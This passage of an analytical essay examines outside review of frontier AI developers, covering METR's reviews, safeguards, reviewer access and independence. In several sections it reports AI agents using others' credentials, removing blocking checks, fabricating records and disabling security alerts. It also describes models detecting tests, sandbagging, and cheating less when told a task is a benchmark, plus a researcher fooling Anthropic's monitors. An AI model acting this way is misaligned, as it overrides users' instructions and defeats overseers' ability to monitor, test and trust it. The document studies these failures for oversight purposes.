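METR recommended offering an answer such as "below 1%", surveying more people, using neutral wording and tracking measures that would give earlier warning of faster progress. In September, Anthropic published much more detailed measurements. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes an index of how much of the company's research AI carries out, and reports that the share led by Claude rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Neither organisation has said that the review prompted the index.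 METR had suggested other measures, such as research spending and the efficiency of algorithms, and Anthropic had its own reasons to measure a change that large.

### Changes to safeguards

Government testing has the clearest record of improving safeguards, because developers have fixed weaknesses that testers found before release. A working attack is hard to dispute. When CAISI's staff hijacked ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI could try the attack itself and check whether a fix stopped it. A claim that a survey was too small or that a model might be hiding its intentions is much harder to check. But the government testers were examining products, so their success is weak evidence about whether reviewing a safety case would have found the same problems.

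Outsiders also found gaps in how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents, and OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards.

Anthropic may have acted on one of METR's recommendations about monitoring. In its March review, METR advised the company to expand monitoring of its programming tool, Claude Code, from 10% to nearly 100%. By August, according to Business Today, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and a monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out. However, the recommendation and the news report may refer to different systems, and Anthropic would have had good reason to monitor that many agents even without METR's advice.

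A reviewer can also miss a safeguard that is not running. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in a later risk report.

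METR worked on three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports during those 11 months. Two were about sabotage, and the third covered only the section on automated research. METR stated that it had not reviewed the sections on chemical and biological weapons, so the gap was outside the scope of its reviews. Reading those sections might not have revealed it anyway. As on the British oil platforms, someone would have had to inspect the actual safeguards, in this case by checking where the filters were running.

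METR's report on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI looked more directly at whether safeguards would work. METR tested the companies' most capable internal models at the time and collected confidential information about how the companies monitored them. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it hard to shut down. Each company received a private report.

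METR does not report that any of the four companies strengthened its safeguards as a result, and it acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. For example, any company could have dropped out without the public knowing. The report mainly gave outsiders their first comparable evidence about a risk inside several companies. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, which would make it easier to tell whether the companies had fixed the weaknesses it found.

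### A possible change of decision

A disagreement in November 2026 may be the closest any of these reviews has come to changing a safety decision. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI assistance lets the company make two years' worth of AI progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans to have taken specific steps by then to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, and it invited METR to examine that claim.

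METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks with clear instructions and results that are easy to grade. Rodriguez reports that the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

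In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR also said that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" how much progress was accelerating, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

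Outsiders cannot easily check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

METR published both documents on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had based this on what it expected "from future models and our overall rate of progress". METR's researchers had been asking Anthropic's staff about this question since August and may have influenced the announcement, but the timing alone does not show that they did.

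There are good reasons to doubt that METR caused the change. An earlier version of the same filing had already warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who runs Anthropic's safety policy, said the day METR published that many of its conclusions matched his own, and that Anthropic had started the project because it expected progress to keep accelerating (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also said the company would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood against its policy. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks being sued.

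Anthropic did not fully accept METR's view either. METR's claim was about models that existed in July, whereas Anthropic said it had not based its decision on its observations of current models. Zinner notes that in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic still said this newer model had not met the threshold, although it called the assessment uncertain.

The review may have affected when Anthropic made its announcement or how confident its leaders felt about it. Establishing that would require records of what they believed before METR arrived and how their views changed. It matters more whether the announcement led to stronger security and monitoring or only to a sentence in a prospectus.

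### What the record leaves out

The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of a comparison group, so nobody knows how much Anthropic would have corrected its reports without METR. Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing Team reviewed the same sabotage reports and might have found some of the same problems. Comparing Anthropic with companies that refuse review would not settle this, because companies that invite reviewers may also be the most willing to correct themselves.

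Counting issues is a poor substitute for a comparison group. METR decides what counts as an issue, how serious it is and when to remove it. Adding a word and running a new experiment can each resolve one issue, although a developer could learn far more about its model from the experiment. The counts also leave out any care a developer took because it knew METR would read the report. The public may never learn about the least successful reviews, because some agreements have allowed companies to withdraw or to veto publication.

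Most of the reviews also came too late to affect a release. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* describes the company's first report as practice for possible future obligations, and that report covered models that customers were already using. Anthropic planned to publish the Opus 4.6 sabotage report shortly after launch. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates the report to 10 February, the day before METR officially started its review.

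The late start also made METR's job easier. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusions about Opus 4.6 partly because people had used the model for weeks or months without a major incident, which was evidence nobody could have had before the release. METR says that without outside evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information about automated research, and would have rated some issues as critical if the answers had not been good enough. An earlier review might therefore have led to a dispute about whether Anthropic knew enough to release the model.

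The gpt-oss review took place before the release. The reviewers had no say in whether to release the model, but they could have influenced the decision indirectly, because OpenAI would have had to reconsider if the stronger simulated attack had raised the model's scores to the "High" level. The scores stayed below that level, so it is unknown what the company would have done.

Unchanged decisions are weak evidence against review when reviewers agree with them. METR has accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low for three groups of models: Opus 4 and 4.1, Opus 4.6, and the July 2026 models. If one group in 20 were too dangerous to use, there would be an 86% chance that all three were safe enough, in which case even a perfect reviewer would have had no reason to stop them. No reviewer is yet on record as telling a developer before a release that a model was too dangerous, so the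 record cannot show whether a developer would listen.

Finally, developers disclose very little about how they make decisions. OpenAI kept its thresholds private, and DeepMind did not make clear whether its safety case had influenced any decision. Anthropic publishes more of its reasoning, but METR's reviews do not record what its executives had planned before they read the criticism, or whether anyone argued for a delay. If a review had led an executive to add a safeguard or wait a month, outsiders might see only the finished product and a safety report with no sign of the change.

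## How far lessons from other industries apply to AI developers

AI reviews have a short track record, so people who design them borrow from older industries. Brundage and colleagues look for lessons in food testing, consumer products, aviation, computer security and financial auditing, but warn that these lessons do not solve the problems specific to AI. A lesson is most likely to apply if AI shares the conditions that made review work in the original industry.

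Six conditions seem to matter most for external review. Review is easier if the product changes slowly, accidents or violations are common enough to count, and engineers know how the product can fail. It also helps to have an agreed level of acceptable risk, enough qualified outside reviewers, and time to finish the review before the decision.

| Condition | Factory pollution | Nuclear power | Airliners | AI in late 2026 |
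|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly changing product | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Record of accidents or violations | Yes, from direct measurements | Few disasters, many smaller faults | Yes, including near misses | Some incidents, no catastrophe |
| Known ways of failing | Yes | Largely | Largely | Only some |
| Agreed level of acceptable risk | Legal limits | Licence conditions | Certification rules | No |
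| Enough qualified outsiders | Yes | Yes, many on loan from other plants | Too few at the regulator | No |
| Time to review before the decision | Less important, because inspectors return | Yes | Yes | Rarely |

The older industries don't meet every condition either. The FAA had years to study the Boeing 737 MAX, but it had too few engineers to check the plane without relying on Boeing. AI is unusual because it fails to fully meet any of the six conditions.

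### Review time and release dates

METR's review of Anthropic's argument on automated research shows how quickly a review can fall behind a developer's latest model. The review began on 6 March 2026 and was published 63 days later, on 8 May (METR, 2026). Thirty-two days in, Anthropic gave selected companies access to a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR noted that the review did not apply to this model because it covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR had tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

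| What METR reviewed | Start (2026) | Publication | Days | Newer models released meanwhile include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 11 February | 12 March | 29 | Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model |
| Argument on automated research | 6 March | 8 May | 63 | Mythos Preview |
| Later argument on automated research | Mid-August | 5 November | About 80 | Mythos 5.1 |

Anthropic's Mythos models are its most capable line. Anthropic released Mythos Preview on 7 April, Mythos 5 on 9 June and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO* dates Mythos 5.2 to 9 November. The gaps between releases were 63, 84 and 69 days, an average of 72. If a 63-day review began on the day of a release, its findings would describe the newest model in the line for only nine days after publication, on average.

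OpenAI released models even faster: GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, GPT-5.4 on 5 March and GPT-5.5 on 23 April, at gaps of 56, 28 and 49 days. A 63-day review of any of the first three would have ended after the next release. Some of these releases were small updates that may not have needed a full review, but someone has to check that an update is small.

Anthropic received reviewers' criticism much earlier than the public did, so the published dates make reviews look slower than they are for the developer. METR sent Anthropic its list of disagreements on automated research after 19 days, before Mythos Preview came out. Anthropic had a draft of the earlier sabotage review after 14 days. A developer that wanted criticism before a release could therefore get much of it by waiting about three weeks.

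Companies also use models internally before releasing them, so release dates understate the problem. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October 2026, roughly one a month. Anthropic's August risk report covered events only up to 15 July. The blogger thezvi comments in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such a lag would have seemed fine a year earlier. METR published its verdict on the report's claims about automated research 113 days after 15 July.

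METR's separate assessment of Anthropic's progress was more up to date because its researchers had access to internal data until late October. Continuous access may be the only way for reviewers to keep up if AI continues to accelerate AI research. As Rodriguez points out, the faster each generation arrives, the less time there is to check that a model is safe before it helps build the next one.

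### Too few accidents and no agreed limit

AI developers now have some near misses to learn from. OpenAI gives AI "auditing agents" large amounts of computing power to search for failures in its models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), these agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records without telling the user. In another case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, and the agent applied the instruction to security alerts too and turned them off.

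Near misses are more useful in aviation than in AI development because the same aviation hazards last for years. Once the FAA corrected the procedures near Las Vegas, pilots who later flew there benefited. An AI developer can train a model not to turn off alerts, but the next model may misread a different instruction, and it may have abilities that make such a mistake more serious.

Even with good evidence, a reviewer needs a standard to judge it against. Pollution inspectors in Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause "severe harm" by scheming, but its safety case did not define the term. DeepMind had written in related work that society should decide which harms are severe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* accepts that society has not agreed on this, but argues that the developer must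 then state the scale of harm it has in mind. The reviewers had to write their own definition: more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list how much risk to accept among the field's unsolved problems. They also find that AI safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management and may undermine it. Without an agreed limit, two organisations can agree on a conclusion but mean different things by it. Anthropic and METR both called the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low", but one person might use those words for a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and another for 1 in 100,000.

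### Models that recognise tests

When an engineer measures the smoke from a factory's chimney, the owner can know about the test, but the chimney can't detect it. An AI model may be able to detect that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. This can make the evidence unreliable for both the developer and the reviewer, because the model may behave differently during tests.

The closest precedent is Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers noticed the difference when they measured the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. An AI model can learn to behave differently during tests without anyone programming it to. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers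 believe. Models might also deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

Models from several companies show evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that they are being tested. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes research that found it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The problem also seems to be growing. OpenAI says that each generation of its models is better at detecting tests, so a new model may recognise a simulation that its predecessor did not. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* quotes Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5.2 and its public counterpart, Fable 5.2, more often express suspicion that they are being tested than any of its other recent models do.

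The evidence does not support correcting for this by simply assuming that models behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied whether six OpenAI models heeded warnings they came across during long tasks. They compared the results of a safety test with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

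The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the gap. Infobae reports that they succeeded in 61% of attempts in which they correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, but in only 23% of those in which they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the task. When Hsu and Arnesen varied the instructions, telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose, rightly or wrongly, changed its behaviour substantially. The test only approximated real situations, and six models from one company are a small sample.

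*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small test in which Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task that tempts models to cheat. This fell to 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Even so, tests may make one developer's models look worse than they are and another's look better, and the direction of the error could change with the next version.

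In the earlier calculation, a reviewer who caught 60% of unsafe models reduced the average loss from 5 to 2.95. If unsafe models recognised half of the tests and behaved well in them, the reviewer would catch only 30%, and the average loss would rise to 4.45. If they recognised more than about two-thirds, the developer would do better to ignore the reviewer's flags. Repeating the same test would not help, because the model could recognise it again.

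A model that notices it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. This weakens methodology reviews in particular, because reviewers rely on the developer's own results. They can ask how often the model seemed to notice the test and whether it behaves the same way in real use, but both questions are hard to answer. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness of being tested into words, so counting the times it did would underestimate how often it was aware.

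### Arguments that a model is not capable enough

AI developers often want their next model to have useful but dangerous abilities that the current one lacks, whereas an oil company writing a safety case for a platform is not trying to make fires more likely.

An argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability may go out of date sooner than the developer expects. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that Google DeepMind, in its documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, any models the company develops before the next regular test will also stay below the danger level. This is reasonable only if the threshold leaves enough margin for progress between tests.

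METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. A safety margin that would have lasted a year at the old pace would last about six months at the new one, or four to eight months across the range. A developer that still tested once a year could pass the danger level months before its next test.

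Proving that a model lacks an ability is also hard. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in penetration testing, in which companies hire experts to attack their own computer systems. An easy break-in shows that the defences are weak, but if the experts fail, a government with more time and money might still succeed. Likewise, when testers fail to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, a better method might have worked.

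### Few reviewers and shared blind spots

INPO sent about 20 people to inspect a single nuclear plant for four weeks, which is around 18 person-months of work. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, and some of the six reviewers had never worked on a safety case before.

One organisation, METR, does much of the reviewing. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but it cannot cover every subject. For example, it lacked the expertise in cybersecurity and biological weapons to investigate deeply whether AI research gives early warning of automation in other fields.

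In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to give six METR researchers nearly the same access as employees. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, whereas large banks have teams of resident examiners. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in more outside scrutiny, but his point about the number of reviewers is hard to dispute. He suggests judging the arrangement by whether Anthropic admits more reviewers as its models become more capable.

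Hiring more reviewers is difficult because many of the best-qualified experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but allow other experts to help if they disclose their shares. They also suggest training academics as auditors. Independent laboratories that test consumer products show that demand can eventually create enough qualified reviewers, but these laboratories took decades to develop their methods.

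A larger pool of reviewers would help less if they all tended to miss the same flaws. Suppose a developer misses 20 flaws and each reviewer catches 60% of the remaining flaws that their methods can detect. If those methods can detect all 20, the first reviewer leaves eight flaws and a second reduces that to about three. If the developer and both reviewers use methods that cannot detect ten of the flaws, the first reviewer leaves 14 and the second reduces that to between 11 and 12.

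METR and Anthropic share some limits. Anthropic's tests of automated research had become too easy for Opus 4.6, and METR then had trouble measuring Mythos Preview with its own tests. METR estimated that the model could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, with a plausible range from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, but six months later METR's own evidence included informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated how much AI had helped them. METR also had better data, but its use of polls suggests that neither organisation has many good measures.

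To guard against shared blind spots, farmers, processing plants and government inspectors test milk separately, with different methods and incentives. AI reviewers could similarly come from different fields. DeepMind's reviewers included specialists in the safety of engineered systems, who looked for ordinary industrial accidents and found the CrowdStrike failure. They also recommend that each reviewer, working alone, list the ways a system could cause harm before reading the developer's list or discussing it with the group.

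### Where AI is easier to review

Some things are much easier to study in AI than in older industries. Nobody can repeat an oil platform fire a thousand times to see which safeguard fails first, but a reviewer with enough access can test identical copies of a model in the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. Peralice, for example, found the change in Fable 5.2's behaviour by adding a single sentence.

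Software can log every command that an AI agent runs, whereas the crew at Nut Island kept no record of the sewage they diverted into Boston Harbor. Hsu and Arnesen used such logs to compare tests with real use, much as researchers tested Volkswagen's cars on the road. The logs have gaps if monitoring is incomplete, and outsiders usually need the developer's permission to see them.

AI reviewers would also have far fewer organizations to cover than OSHA, which had to choose among thousands of dangerous workplaces. Only twelve AI developers had published safety policies by December 2025, and a well-staffed body could examine all of them every year. But reviewers would depend on a handful of clients for their income. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's income. If every client paid the same amount, a firm would need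 at least seven clients to stay within the 15% limit and ten to stay within the 10% limit.

Finally, reviewers can use AI themselves. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI system read the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote during tests. This helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and exposed many cases of cheating. AI could also help six people read far more of a company's documents than they could alone, which partly answers Krell's objection. But an AI reviewer may have the same weaknesses as the model it checks, particularly if the same company built both.

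### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson from other industries | Does it apply to AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Have someone else repeat some of the measurements | Yes | Tests on a model are easy to rerun, although the model may recognise them |
| Inspect safeguards as well as documents | Yes | A safeguard can fail in practice however well the developer describes it |
| Tell staff about a review before they commit themselves | Yes | The people making the decisions have the same habits as anyone else |
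| Inspect on a regular schedule | With changes | A new model can arrive between inspections |
| Require a safety case before operation | With changes | The argument expires as models become more capable |
| Share near misses across the industry | With changes | The next model may fail differently, so companies need to share them quickly |
| Borrow inspectors from other companies | With changes | AI companies are fierce competitors, and many experts own shares in them |
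| Treat years of safe operation as evidence | No | A new model has no such record |
| Certify a product once against a fixed test | No | Models change quickly and may outgrow or recognise the test |
| Fine companies that exceed a limit on overall risk | Not yet | Nobody has agreed on the limit or can measure the risk accurately |

The case for inspecting safeguards is especially strong. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort (METR, 2026). METR still thinks this would be very hard for current models, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Reviewers would have struggled to learn either fact from a written safety case.

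Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year. A new training run, release or serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would continuously monitor the models' everyday behaviour. This would avoid repeating the whole review for every model, but it depends on recognising which changes are important. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how much more capable a model must become before it needs a new review.

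Fines could work sooner for narrower failures that a reviewer can measure. For example, a regulator could check whether a developer is running a filter it promised, and fine it for leaving the filter off, without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

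## Who chooses the reviewer, what the reviewer sees, and what may be published

A reviewer can improve a developer's reasoning only if it sees the relevant evidence while the developer can still act on it. For a review to deter overstatement, someone whose opinion matters to the developer has to learn about a bad finding. Both depend on the terms of the review, which developers and reviewers mostly negotiate in private. The developer usually has the stronger position because it can refuse the review.

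Publication is the hardest term to agree on. Information that helps a reviewer judge a model's risks can also help a competitor build a similar model. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic became more open during the talks, according to a person familiar with them.

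### When Anthropic must accept a review

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires a full external review of a risk report only if the company's trustees request it or if the report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the company's threshold for automated AI research.

Anthropic lets the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust each declare a report too heavily redacted to judge. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted version and could complain. The company itself decides whether a model is "highly capable".

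In August 2026 Anthropic did not believe it had reached the threshold, so its risk report that month did not need a review. In November it told investors that it had. The next risk report is due by mid-February 2027 and could be the first that requires a review. But Anthropic based its announcement on what it expected from future models, so it could argue that none of the models in the report is "highly capable". A summary table in the policy is less ambiguous. It lists external review among the company's plans for this threshold and does not mention redactions.

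Since April 2026, the trustees have also had the power to request a review of a whole report or of particular sections, in public or in private, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. thezvi points out that they did not request a review of the August report and thinks they should request one next time.

Anthropic invited outside scrutiny of the August report anyway. METR reviewed the sections on misalignment and automated research, and SecureBio began reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. The trustees may have seen no need to ask for more. Their power would matter most if Anthropic stopped inviting reviewers or showed them only the safest parts of a report.

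The policy's 30-day limit for reviewers' comments looks optimistic. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) dates the report's publication to 14 August. METR's *Updates* dates its reviews of the two sections to 20 October and 5 November, 67 and 83 days later. Anthropic may publish a new report after only three months, so the second review came out shortly before a new report could have replaced this one.

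The policy has fairly strict rules about independence. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not be related to, dating or living with anyone at the company. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They also assess whether the company's redactions were reasonable and whether any of them hide the grounds for a disagreement.

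The policy does not require Anthropic to answer the reviewer or change a decision. The company can also rewrite the clause, and it revised the policy four times between February and July 2026. Changes require the board's approval but only consultation with the trustees.

### Three levels of access at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside reviewer who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic is creating three tiers of outside evaluator, and only those in the top tier are embedded. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact their work. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and much more access.

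The six METR researchers are in the top tier, with company laptops, desks and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. The researchers cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or, by default, the design of the models. Anthropic worries that design details could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors. For the same reason, METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six have found.

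Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that METR is at Anthropic by agreement, whereas a bank cannot end its examiners' work because they answer to a regulator with legal powers.

The table compares the main arrangements at Anthropic with the terms Apollo Research negotiated at OpenAI.

| | Formal review under Anthropic's policy | METR inside Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo Research inside OpenAI |
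|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer? | Anthropic, with the trustees' approval | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | Not specified | METR, from donations | Not announced | Not announced |
| What can the reviewer see? | The risk report, with only legally necessary redactions | Most internal systems | One chapter of the August report | Selected models and records, and approved staff |
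| When? | Within 30 days of receiving the report | Since October 2026 | After publication of the report | Over four months |
| What can the developer redact? | Confidential information | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Anything, by withholding approval | Confidential information, including evidence |
| Can it veto publication? | No | No | Yes | No, but it can block some facts learned from staff |
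| Must it respond to findings? | No | No duty announced | No duty announced | No duty announced |

Under Anthropic's policy, the reviewer in a formal external review can publish criticism without permission, but SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission. SecureBio's review could still improve the chapter, because Anthropic will read it even if the public does not. But it would be much weaker evidence that the chapter is sound, because readers could not know whether Anthropic would have approved a hostile version. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after the review.

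### Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator in September 2026, before reaching its agreement with METR. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* describes plans for Accenture's staff to observe models during training, speak directly to Anthropic's employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Accenture's access was still limited in October, when Anthropic said all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage.

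Anthropic pays for this work directly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or about $200 million a year. For comparison, METR raised around $71 million in commitments for all its projects in the six months to August 2026.

Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's success. The companies formed a joint business group to sell services based on Claude and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on it. Accenture also gave tens of thousands of its developers access to Claude Code. An evaluation that damaged Claude's reputation could hurt Accenture's sales. iTnews' *Accenture to train 30,000 staff on Anthropic's Claude* notes that Accenture has a similar deal with OpenAI, so working for a competitor would not remove the conflict.

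On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. They argued that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the leading AI companies, a condition Accenture does not meet. They also said that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, and that no payment should depend on its findings.

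There is a case for using Accenture despite this. It is huge and has many other clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic's business more easily than a small firm that reviews only AI developers. Qualified reviewers are also scarce, and Accenture can hire on a scale that METR cannot. But the pollution auditors in Gujarat reported far more honestly when a central fund paid them and the factories had not chosen them. Anthropic accepts part of this lesson and says that in the long term the money for reviews should come from pooled or government sources.

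METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies or their executives, so it does not have to fear losing a client. It does use free access and computing credits from the companies it evaluates, and a reviewer that needs a developer's cooperation still has a reason to stay on good terms with it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

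### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower. The table summarises them using OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors' own announcements and the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Length | An important limit |
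|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months | Assessors can speak freely only with approved staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not announced | The work covers one training run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Transluce cannot publish results about models used only internally |
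| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not announced | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

METR will set its own priorities within the training run it examines. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. The two have also preliminarily agreed on a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope. Goodfire's findings go mainly to the people building the models, so its role is closer to consulting than to review, though it could still make the models safer.

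These terms give assessors more time than some earlier reviewers had. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, outside investigators spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how small rules can shape what a reviewer learns. Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for their conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly how these conditions limited its work as an essential part of the agreement.

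Conversations with staff have tighter rules. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it affects the conclusions.

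OpenAI has legitimate reasons to check such statements, because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But the approved list is likely to leave out people whose worries have never reached a manager. At the defence contractor Bamberger described, an outsider who could speak only to people management had chosen might have missed most of the unreported misconduct.

None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages either. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews with employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

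OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how test results affect decisions to release models. This may be the most useful part of the programme, because outsiders have almost no evidence about that now. But thezvi points out that none of the current assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

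### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason for the firings. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), reports that OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

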